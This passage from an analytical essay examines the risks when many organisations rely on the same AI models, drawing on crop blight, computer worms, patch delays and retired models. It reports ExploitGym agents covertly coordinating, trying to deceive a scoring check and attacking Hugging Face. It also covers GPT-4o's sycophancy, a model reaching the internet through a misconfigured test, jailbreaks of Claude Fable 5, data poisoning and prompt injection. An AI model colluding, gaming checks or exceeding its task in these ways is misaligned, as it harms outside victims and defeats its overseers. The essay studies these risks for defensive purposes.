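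Canola also has resistance that comes from many genes, each with a small effect. This resistance has lasted much longer in Europe and Australia, probably in part because no single change in the pathogen defeats it, but evidence is growing that pathogens can adapt to it too.

Withdrawing a defeated resistance gene does not return the pathogen population to its earlier state, because growers usually drop a variety at about the time its resistance fails, when the strain that defeats it may already be dominant. According to *Pathogen Populations Evolve to Greater Race Complexity in Agricultural Systems*, the ability to defeat a resistance gene reduces the fitness of the barley scald fungus so little that it can remain common after growers stop using the gene. *Deciphering a pathogen's evolution* (2026) compares wheat powdery mildew in the north-western Himalayas in 1994–1998 and 2015–2019. Later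 samples could defeat more resistance genes on average, but the fungus as a whole was less diverse, as would happen if a few successful strains had replaced many others.

Popularity therefore makes a crop's defence fail sooner and increases the loss when it does. This matters for the analogy with AI only if something adapts to models in the same way. Ordinary inputs don't, since a rare condition doesn't become more common because a popular model misdiagnoses it. The closest equivalent is people who try to get round a model's refusals, keep the requests that work and share them with others. Unlike pathogens, they have a goal and can choose their target before they start.

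### Why attackers prefer popular products

In February 2004 the computer scientist Ed Felten analysed this choice in a blog post called *Monoculture*. He called the extra security risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". The penalty arises because attackers prefer popular products, where a successful attack reaches more victims, and because infections spread faster when each machine an infected one contacts is more likely to run the same product.

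How strongly attackers prefer popular products depends on what an attack costs to develop. If an attack costs $100,000 to develop and earns $10 from each victim, it is profitable only when it reaches more than 10,000 victims. An attacker would leave a product with 5,000 users alone but might attack one with 50,000, even if both had the same flaw. Profit doesn't affect which plants a fungus infects, so a rare crop variety with the same weakness as a common one doesn't get this protection.

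We can estimate the speed of spread in a similar way. Suppose each infected machine tries to infect *k* others before someone cleans it, and a share *c* of all machines run the product. Each infection then causes *k* × *c* new ones on average. The outbreak grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. With *k* = 2.5, the threshold is *c* = 40%.

That happens to match a result that Geer cites in *The Evolution of Security* (acmqueue, 2007). In simulations at George Mason University, the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. But the threshold depends heavily on *k*. A worm that tries 1,000 machines can spread among the users of any product with a market share above 0.1%, so a small market share protects a product only from slow worms. Outbreaks can also stay small among the users of popular products. The Storm worm reached at most 1% of its possible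 victims.

Geer also describes an experiment with honeybees. A queen mates with about 12 males on average, so her workers have different fathers. Researchers compared such colonies with colonies whose queen had mated once. Both kinds were equally likely to become infected, but the mixed colonies withstood the effects much better. Geer calls it speculative to apply this result to computers. If it does apply, variety among computers does little to prevent the first infection but limits how many of them the infection harms.

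Felten noted that the penalty also gives buyers a reason to choose a less popular product, although the desire for compatibility usually leads them to the popular one. He added that each person who adopts the popular product raises the penalty for everyone else who uses it, and has no reason to take that harm into account. Buyers may therefore end up with more uniformity than is good for them as a group.

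As with crops and software, a widely used AI model is a more attractive target, and each new user adds to the risk for the others. If an attacker learns how to make the model reveal private information, the same trick may work on many companies that have built products on it, so each new customer makes the trick a little more valuable. The analogy mostly fails for speed of spread, because tricking one company's model does not make it attack the next company's. The attacker has to deliver the input to each of them, or put it somewhere that many models will read it, such as a popular web page.

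### Three kinds of attack

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to make all its new desktop computers run almost identical software. The office of its chief information officer asked for a workshop on the security risks, which brought together 18 speakers from universities and industry that October. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, presents the findings that he and Ken Birman, both of Cornell University, drew from it. (Fred Schneider is not the Bruce Schneier who warned about Windows.) They divided attacks into three classes according to who introduces the weakness:

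| Class of attack | Source of the weakness | Effect of making all machines alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An administrator or user sets up a machine badly | Fewer weaknesses, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone |
| Technology | A software company makes an error in design or programming | More damage, because every machine has the same error |
| Trust | A network's designer lets machines trust one another too much | Fewer ways in than a varied network offers |

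The entry for trust attacks is the least obvious. Machines on an organisation's network usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who controls one can often move on to the rest. If the machines are all different, the network has more kinds of weakness, and the attacker needs to exploit only one. Schneier's objection that an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part rests on the same reasoning.

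Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with uniform desktops, but add artificial diversity, which varies each copy of a program at random, and reduce how far the machines trust each other. They later wrote in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the conventional view of software monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads".

Their conclusion depends on how common each class of attack is. The participants thought configuration attacks were the easiest and probably the most common, but they had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. The mix also changes. If uniform machines remove the easy configuration mistakes, attackers will turn to design errors and misplaced trust. A government with skilled hackers has little reason to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so the attacks defenders see today are a poor guide to later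 ones. The boom-and-bust cycle in crops is similar, except that attackers don't have to wait for a useful mutation.

For AI models, configuration covers the instructions an organisation gives the model and the systems it lets the model use. Technology attacks exploit weaknesses in the model itself, and trust attacks exploit how the model handles documents and messages from elsewhere. Sharing a hosted model gives organisations less protection against configuration attacks than the Air Force could expect from identical desktops, because each customer still writes its own instructions and decides what the model can reach. A supplier can offer safe default settings, but customers can change many of them.

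Using different models does not prevent configuration mistakes either. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a security test, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Meta compared the incident to earlier ones at other AI companies, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). If the comparison is right, companies with different models made similar mistakes in setting up their tests.

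The workshop also concluded that a successful standard is a form of monoculture. Different web browsers run the same scripting language, for instance, so an attack on how that language works can affect all of them. Two organisations with different AI models may be exposed in the same way if both models connect to email or databases by the same method.

### How many attacks break a group of models

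Identical desktops share every programming error, but two different AI models may or may not share a given weakness. Researchers usually test for shared weaknesses by measuring attack transfer, or whether an attack built against one model also works on another. Transfer rates measure how widely one attack works, but not how many attacks someone would need to break a whole group of models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. It finds the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, and divides by the number of models:

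systemic adversarial robustness = fewest attacks needed / number of models

Suppose one attack breaks five of eight models and a second breaks the other three. Two attacks are enough to break all eight, so the robustness is 2/8, or 0.25. If every model needed its own attack, the robustness would be 1. Testing each model separately would give the same result in both cases, because all eight can be broken. The robustness is also 1 if no set of attacks can break the chosen share of the models, so a score of 1 can mean either that the models have different weaknesses or that they have few weaknesses.

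Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on programs that read handwritten digits. They trained three groups of 20 programs, with different amounts of variety in their design and training, and found that the most varied group needed the most attacks. They then trained 20 varied programs on labels from one teacher. Breaking 85% of the group now took substantially fewer attacks, although each program on its own was about as hard to break as before.

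For language models, they used 100 requests for harmful content from a standard test set, and counted a model as broken if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. They measured two groups of models, fine-tuned both on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and measured again. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus and measured a third time. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group:

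| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning moved the eight models towards a monoculture but did not make them one, since a single attack would break every model in a complete monoculture. On average, each attack broke about 1.5 of the original models and about 2 of the fine-tuned ones. Breaking four of the original models took about two attacks, and breaking the other four took more than three additional attacks. An attacker who wants to reach many organisations and doesn't care which ones can stop after the first four.

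DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the larger effect on the eight models from different developers, while Claude's had the larger effect on the mostly Qwen group. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that neither teacher is consistently worse. The effect of a common teacher therefore seems to depend on the models it teaches and their earlier training.

These results call for caution. The researchers had full access to the weights of the fairly small open models they tested, access that an outsider attacking a hosted model would not have. Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is usually impractical, so they looked for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. Even if each search were perfect, this method's estimate for eight models could be up to about three times the true number. The work is also a preprint, and its main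 text and appendix differ on which models were in each group and which version of Opus supplied the outputs.

The language-model comparison also cannot separate the effect of a common teacher from the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals whatever data it uses, and a model that refuses less often is easier to break with any attack. In a separate group of ten small language models, robustness across the group fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The larger drop across the group suggests that the models gained a shared weakness as well as a general one. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a second set of the same models on outputs from several different teachers and compare the two sets.

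### Failures that need no attacker

Many of an AI model's mistakes happen when someone asks an ordinary question in good faith, so nobody has to search for the weakness. How soon a weakness appears depends on how rare the triggering input is and how often people use the model.

The example of 100 hospitals assumed that each type of case reaches every hospital. Suppose instead that all 100 use one model, which always fails on a rare combination of symptoms that occurs in one case in 100,000. If each hospital sees 100 cases a day, together they see 10,000, so this error occurs somewhere about every ten days. Any one hospital sees the combination about once in three years. The chance of two or more errors on the same day is about 0.5%, or roughly two such days a year.

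This shared flaw therefore causes a steady series of separate errors. The hospitals never all fail at once, so patients can still go to another one nearby. But the errors are harder to notice, because no single hospital sees enough of them to recognise a pattern. One error also does not make the next more likely, whereas an infected plant can infect the plants around it.

The third link, reaching everyone, holds if something delivers the same input to all the hospitals at about the same time. A new virus could do this, or a new drug that they all start prescribing in the same week. A faulty change to a hosted model would have the same effect, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

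### Poisoned data

Models can acquire the same fault from shared training data. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in data that developers will use for training, so that the resulting model misbehaves, perhaps only when its input contains a particular phrase. The software equivalent is tampering with a code library that many programs include. Contaminated seed sold to many farms is a closer match than a disease, because the fault arrives with the seed and does not have to spread from farm to farm.

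How far poisoned data can reach depends on how many models are trained on it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that people outside the AI companies have fine-tuned open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. If someone had tampered with a collection of those outputs, models from all five developers could have acquired the same fault. Checking the collection for suspicious examples might not be enough, since experiments on subliminal learning found that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. That effect was strongest when the teacher and student had the same base model, so it is less of a worry for models with different origins.

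Experiments on emergent misalignment are indirect evidence that poisoned data on one subject could affect a model's behaviour on others. But the training sets in those experiments consisted largely of bad answers, while a poisoner would usually control only a small part of a much larger training set, so the experiments don't show how little poisoned data would be enough.

### When the copies act together

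AI agents can also affect each other through messages. A language model reads its instructions and other material as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document or message can work as an instruction. If an agent acts on a message and then sends similar messages to other agents, a fault can spread much as a worm does. In the calculation for worms, *c* would be the share of agents that act on the message when they read it.

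In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but many found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

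The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, dividing up the work and assigning it to each other. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

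The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test scored answers, so that they could trick the scoring program. When one agent showed that it could get in, the share of agents on the message board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Their reasoning also showed a general tendency to help their "peers".

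About 95% of the participating agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents were the attackers, and the loss fell on a company outside the group. In the monoculture argument, the uniform members are usually the victims, and they all fail together. A field of potatoes or an office full of Windows computers is a poor analogy for this case, because potatoes don't share plans and a worm's copies usually follow instructions that a person wrote in advance.

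Communication also makes each agent in a group more likely to learn of a weakness. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents, working alone, has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system. On average, about six would succeed. If the agents share what they find, there is about a 99.8% chance that at least one succeeds and all 1,200 get the method. The same would be true if the agents used different models, as long as they could read and use each other's messages.

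How much the sameness of the agents contributed is therefore uncertain. Copies of one model might be more likely to respond to a message in the same way, which would help explain why so many joined so quickly. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part too. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could also explain this. The over-90% figure also covers only agents that had already found the message board, usually because they had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. No comparison group of agents ran several companies' models under the same conditions.

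The agents also shared a mistake. After reading the paper that describes the test, they assumed that a scoring program would examine records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents repeated this assumption to one another, but as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI was not using such a program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead they spent days trying to deceive a nonexistent check, and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about it.

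The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from the report. They say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out others.

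OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. Its technical report argues that those safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the outside investigators did not assess that claim. Nairametrics reports that by early October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious case OpenAI had found. That count includes any kind of unauthorised activity, so it doesn't measure how often agents have worked together.

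## Whether one supplier can repair every user at once

The fourth step in the monoculture argument is that repair comes too late to prevent serious harm. A shared weakness may do little damage if someone can remove it quickly, and uniformity can help because one correction suits every user. Seed companies, for example, replaced Texas cytoplasm after one cycle of seed production. With AI models, the speed of repair depends on where the model runs and whether anyone knows how to correct it. A supplier that can correct a model for every customer can also withdraw it from all of them.

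### Why uniform systems can be easier to defend

When many computers run the same program, its maker can find a fault once, write one fix and test it on one version. Ten different programs would need ten teams to do the same work, and some of those teams would probably be less skilled. Partly for this reason, Bruce Schneier preferred one well-protected system to two weaker ones.

Users of one system also benefit from each other's error reports. In the earlier example, 100 hospitals share an AI model that fails on a rare combination of symptoms, which appears at one hospital or another about every ten days. If staff notice and report one such error in ten, the first report comes after ten errors on average, or about 100 days. The supplier can then correct the model for every hospital.

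Now suppose each hospital has its own model from its own supplier, and each model has a different flaw of this kind. A single hospital takes about 27 years to accumulate ten errors. Counted up to each hospital's own first report, the errors total about 1,000, compared with ten for the shared model. Variety therefore has a disadvantage that warnings about monoculture usually omit. The calculation favors uniformity, though, because it assumes that the supplier acts on the first report and that its correction works immediately for everyone.

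### How long patches take to reach users

A patch (a correction to a program already in use) protects a computer only after someone installs it. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, measured how patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs spread across 8.4 million computers. Schneier summarizes the study in *Research on Patch Deployment*.

One of these vulnerabilities affected both Adobe's Flash Player and its Reader, because Reader has its own code for playing Flash content inside PDFs. Updates for the two programs went out through different channels, and the number of vulnerable computers fell at different rates. Patching of Reader began nine days after the flaw became public. A person could update one program and still be exposed through the other. Some computers also had copies of the same program in several folders, and any of those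 copies could remain vulnerable.

Attackers can exploit these delays. Dumitraș (2015), who co-wrote the study, suggests that attacks can be very effective even after the flaw they use becomes public.

Installation can account for most of the delay in repairing a flaw. Suppose, as an invented example, that a patch comes out nine days after a flaw becomes public, and that half of the computers still at risk install it every 30 days. The average computer is then exposed for about 52 days, nine before the patch is released and about 43 between its release and installation. Releasing the patch immediately would remove only the first nine days.

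Organisations that run their own copies of an AI model face the same delays as these computer owners. An organisation that uses one model through several products can also have the Flash problem, because each vendor decides when to move its product to the corrected version.

### When the update is the fault

Suppliers can shorten the wait for repairs by installing updates automatically, but a bad update then reaches everyone quickly too. Dumitraș describes a conflict between security and reliability, because an updating system has to fix security holes quickly without breaking other software on the machine.

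CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 shows the conflict. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the most prominent of several causes of the resulting outage was that one part of the system passed 21 inputs while another worked with a different number. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, CrowdStrike's preliminary report had also blamed a flaw in its content validator, the tool that checks such files before release.

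CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* explains that the company fixed the error by updating the contents of the same file. The update protected machines that had not crashed, but a computer stuck in a loop of crashes and restarts could not reliably receive it, because the failure had disabled the usual way of delivering repairs.

By 24 July, five days after the update, the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's program was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By 29 July it was about 99%, which is close to normal because the count usually varies by about 1% from week to week. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was for the affected machines. For example, if a third of the machines had crashed and 3% of the total were still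 offline, 9% of the crashed machines would still be down.

Releasing an update in stages limits this kind of loss. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other machines would have received protection against new attacks an hour later. A staged release works well for faults that crash a computer immediately, but it can miss faults that take days of ordinary use to notice.

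### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier can change a hosted model without anyone else installing anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

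VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the updated GPT-4o supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). On 2 May, OpenAI reported that users had access to an earlier version.

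OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The Decoder (2025) adds that the training gave too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. People may well give a thumbs up to an answer that agrees with them, so this account fits the earlier explanation of how training on human preferences can increase sycophancy.

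In this case the fourth link mostly failed, because repair began within days and reached everyone. But the repair depended on conditions that other faults may not meet. Users could see the flattery, whereas a patient given a plausible wrong diagnosis might never find out. OpenAI also still had an earlier version that people were content to use. Even so, the rollback could not undo decisions people had made on the model's bad advice.

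Going back to an earlier version removes only what the update added. Many models are sycophantic even before preference training, and models from rival companies share the tendency. The GPT-4o rollback removed an unusually bad case of sycophancy, but no earlier version was entirely free of it. Potato growers in 1845 had a similar problem, because Europe had no strongly blight-resistant variety to go back to.

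### Why a model has no faulty line to correct

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account of the GPT-4o episode to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. OpenAI's account was similarly open, but the repair was of a different kind. CrowdStrike's engineers found a mismatch in the number of inputs and corrected it, whereas OpenAI could identify parts of its training process that had probably contributed, but no single weight that made the model flatter users.

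A programmer can usually fix a faulty line of code without changing the rest of the program. A language model's answers come from a very large number of weights acting together, and the same weights help produce both good and bad answers. A supplier therefore has to change the model's behaviour indirectly, by rewriting its standing instructions, training it further, or filtering certain requests and answers. All of these can affect requests unrelated to the fault.

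Training a model further on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones, as the experiments on emergent misalignment found. The GPT-4o update is another example. OpenAI intended it to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat, but the updated model praised almost any idea.

Filters leave the model's weights unchanged, but they also block harmless requests. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon used prompts that got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the repair by training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. If the classifier blocks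 a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every million coding requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A repair aimed at a few attackers can therefore inconvenience mainly ordinary users.

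Some users complained after the model returned. A group called BridgeMind repeated its coding tests and reported that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from 73.6 to 38.4, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. The group blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores, so they are weak evidence of how much the safeguards worsened the service, though Anthropic's own admission shows that they did worsen it.

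A correct patch closes a programming error however many times someone tries to exploit it, but an attacker can get past an imperfect filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets past its new classifier is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it has other safeguards behind the classifier. But it also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get round a model's safeguards.

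### Commands hidden in data

Databases have had a weakness, called SQL injection, that looks much like one in language models, and engineers know how to prevent it. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types on a web page, and the visitor types a command, the database may carry it out. The developer can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

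Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on AI models. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page, and a model that reads it may obey. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against assuming that the database remedy will work here. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that developers put their own instructions and untrusted material into a single prompt, then trust the response as if the two were securely separated. Current language models do not enforce any such boundary. (David C was a technical director at the centre.)

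Marking a stranger's email as untrusted may help, but the mark is only more text in the same prompt, and the model may ignore it. A supplier can train the model to resist planted instructions more often, but cannot yet guarantee that it will never follow them. A database developer can prevent the equivalent attack by separating commands from data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's warning that prompt injection may never go away as a category, and his advice that organisations concentrate on reducing its impact. For example, a hospital that lets a model read incoming email could stop it from sending out patient records without a person's approval. The hospital's own staff have to make that change, because the supplier does not control what each customer connects to the model. One hundred hospitals using the same model would need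 100 separate repairs. A supplier's ability to correct a fault for everyone at once therefore helps much less with this weakness than with an ordinary software bug.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can later publish a corrected version, but it can't replace or delete the copies other people have downloaded and passed on. After the GPT-4o rollback, the Marketing AI Institute quoted the commentator Roetzer, who pointed out that a faulty open-source model can't be rolled back in the same way. An operator could still go back to an older version on its own.

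Each way of supplying software or a model has advantages and risks of its own:

| | Program with automatic updates | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs a correction | The supplier, on machines that still work | The supplier, for everyone | Each operator |
| Who receives a bad update | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Only operators who install it |
| What happens to the faulty version | It remains on machines that miss the update | The supplier can switch it off | It keeps running wherever someone keeps a copy |
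| What happens if the supplier withdraws | Installed copies usually keep running, without new corrections | Access stops | Copies keep running |

Fine-tuning makes repair harder still. If a developer corrects a base model, versions that other organisations fine-tuned from the old one do not change. Each organisation has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base, then check that the result still does its job. As with Flash Player and Reader, the same flaw can remain in several places, each with different people responsible for it. An organisation may not know that its product contains the flawed model.

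Recall also fails when users want the flaw. If a published model helps with cyberattacks, attackers can keep using their copies after the supplier releases a corrected version that refuses. If the model is hosted, the supplier could block these users, or at least make them find a way around its filter. Crop history has no good equivalent for users who prefer the faulty version, because farmers generally want to stop planting a variety whose resistance gene has been defeated.

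The same lack of control protects operators from their suppliers. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights. Cursor later told committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models of this kind, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. Moonshot could not have switched off Cursor's copy of the weights, but political pressure in the US could still lead Cursor to stop using them, on a timetable Cursor could influence.

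### Losing a model that still works

Crop and software monocultures draw attention to failures, but users of a hosted model can also lose access to it while it still works. A farmer whose seed company stops selling a variety still has this year's plants in the field. A Windows computer usually keeps running after Microsoft stops supporting its version, although it no longer gets patches. A program that relies on a hosted model may stop working as soon as the supplier stops answering its requests. Online subscription software carries a similar risk, so this difference applies to the usual comparison with Windows, not to all software.

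Suppliers routinely retire old models. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop working for companies that build on them, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Fine-tuned versions would stop on the same day, so a company that had trained one on its own data would have to replace it too. The recommended successor to GPT-5 mini cost four times as much per unit of input and two and a half times as much per unit of output.

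Google chose a different method for two of its Gemini models. It planned to send requests for them to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer's program would keep working, but its answers, speed and cost would change. Every customer who did nothing would switch to a new model on the same day. A customer that had tested the old model carefully would have to test the new one.

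### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Claude Fable 5 was suspended without notice. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026).

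The government ordered a partial ban, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they sent requests, so it cut off everyone. The company objected publicly that a possible narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic's later tests supported its objection. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a large interest in the dispute. If the account is right, customers lost Fable 5 because of an ability it shared with models that stayed available.

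Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for some American organisations that the government approved on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision and said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic. According to 9to5Mac, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

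The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could move work to those or to another supplier while they waited. How many did so is unclear. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so organisations had little time to build anything that depended on it. The episode is good evidence that a widely used model can become unavailable overnight, but it is a poor guide to how much that would harm users who had relied on the model for a year.

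The end of the ban did not restore the original terms. At first, most subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance. Anthropic then planned to make them buy extra credits to use it from 8 July, but postponed the change to 12 July after a backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). An Anthropic engineer said the company hoped to return the model to ordinary plans when it had enough capacity. Subscribers who could not afford the credits would lose access to the model, much as they had under the government's order.

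### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor offers programmers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it doesn't trust companies run by Elon Musk. It cites Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

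OpenAI could cut off Cursor because its contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but would not supply new models during that time. Cursor's developers had not caused the cutoff, and nothing was wrong with the models. OpenAI acknowledged that the developers would be affected most.

The immediate stakes were small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would keep adding computing power for its own models in Cursor. Developers could also use OpenAI's models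 by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

Those routes would not have replaced everything. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, noted that several of Cursor's most convenient features depended on model access that went through Cursor itself. A developer with a personal account could therefore keep the model but lose part of the workflow built around it.

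The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of the month. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement, which kept its models in the tool and widened access to its most advanced ones in return for stronger protections on how people could use the models and their outputs. For 96 days, developers had to plan around a withdrawal that depended on the relationship between two companies. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, and Clubic notes that the new protections are described too vaguely to show what would prevent another dispute.

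## Harm from uniform decisions when nothing has failed

Corn with Texas cytoplasm grew well until race T reached it, and the computers that crashed in July 2024 worked until CrowdStrike sent its faulty file. In both analogies, uniformity does harm only after a shock. Critics of shared algorithms argue that uniformity can also do harm without a shock, because when many organisations use one algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, or less fair, even when the algorithm works as intended.

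The corn and Windows cases are little help in judging this claim because nothing in them corresponds to employers' competition for candidates. Employers choose from a limited pool of people, and when one hires a candidate, the others can no longer hire her.

### Two firms and three candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms have only noisy estimates of it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

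Suppose three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, are ordered from highest to lowest true value, and Ann is worth so much more than the others that each firm cares only about hiring her. We can generate the rankings with the Mallows model, one of the two types Kleinberg and Raghavan studied. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. In this example, the factor is 2 for the private evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.

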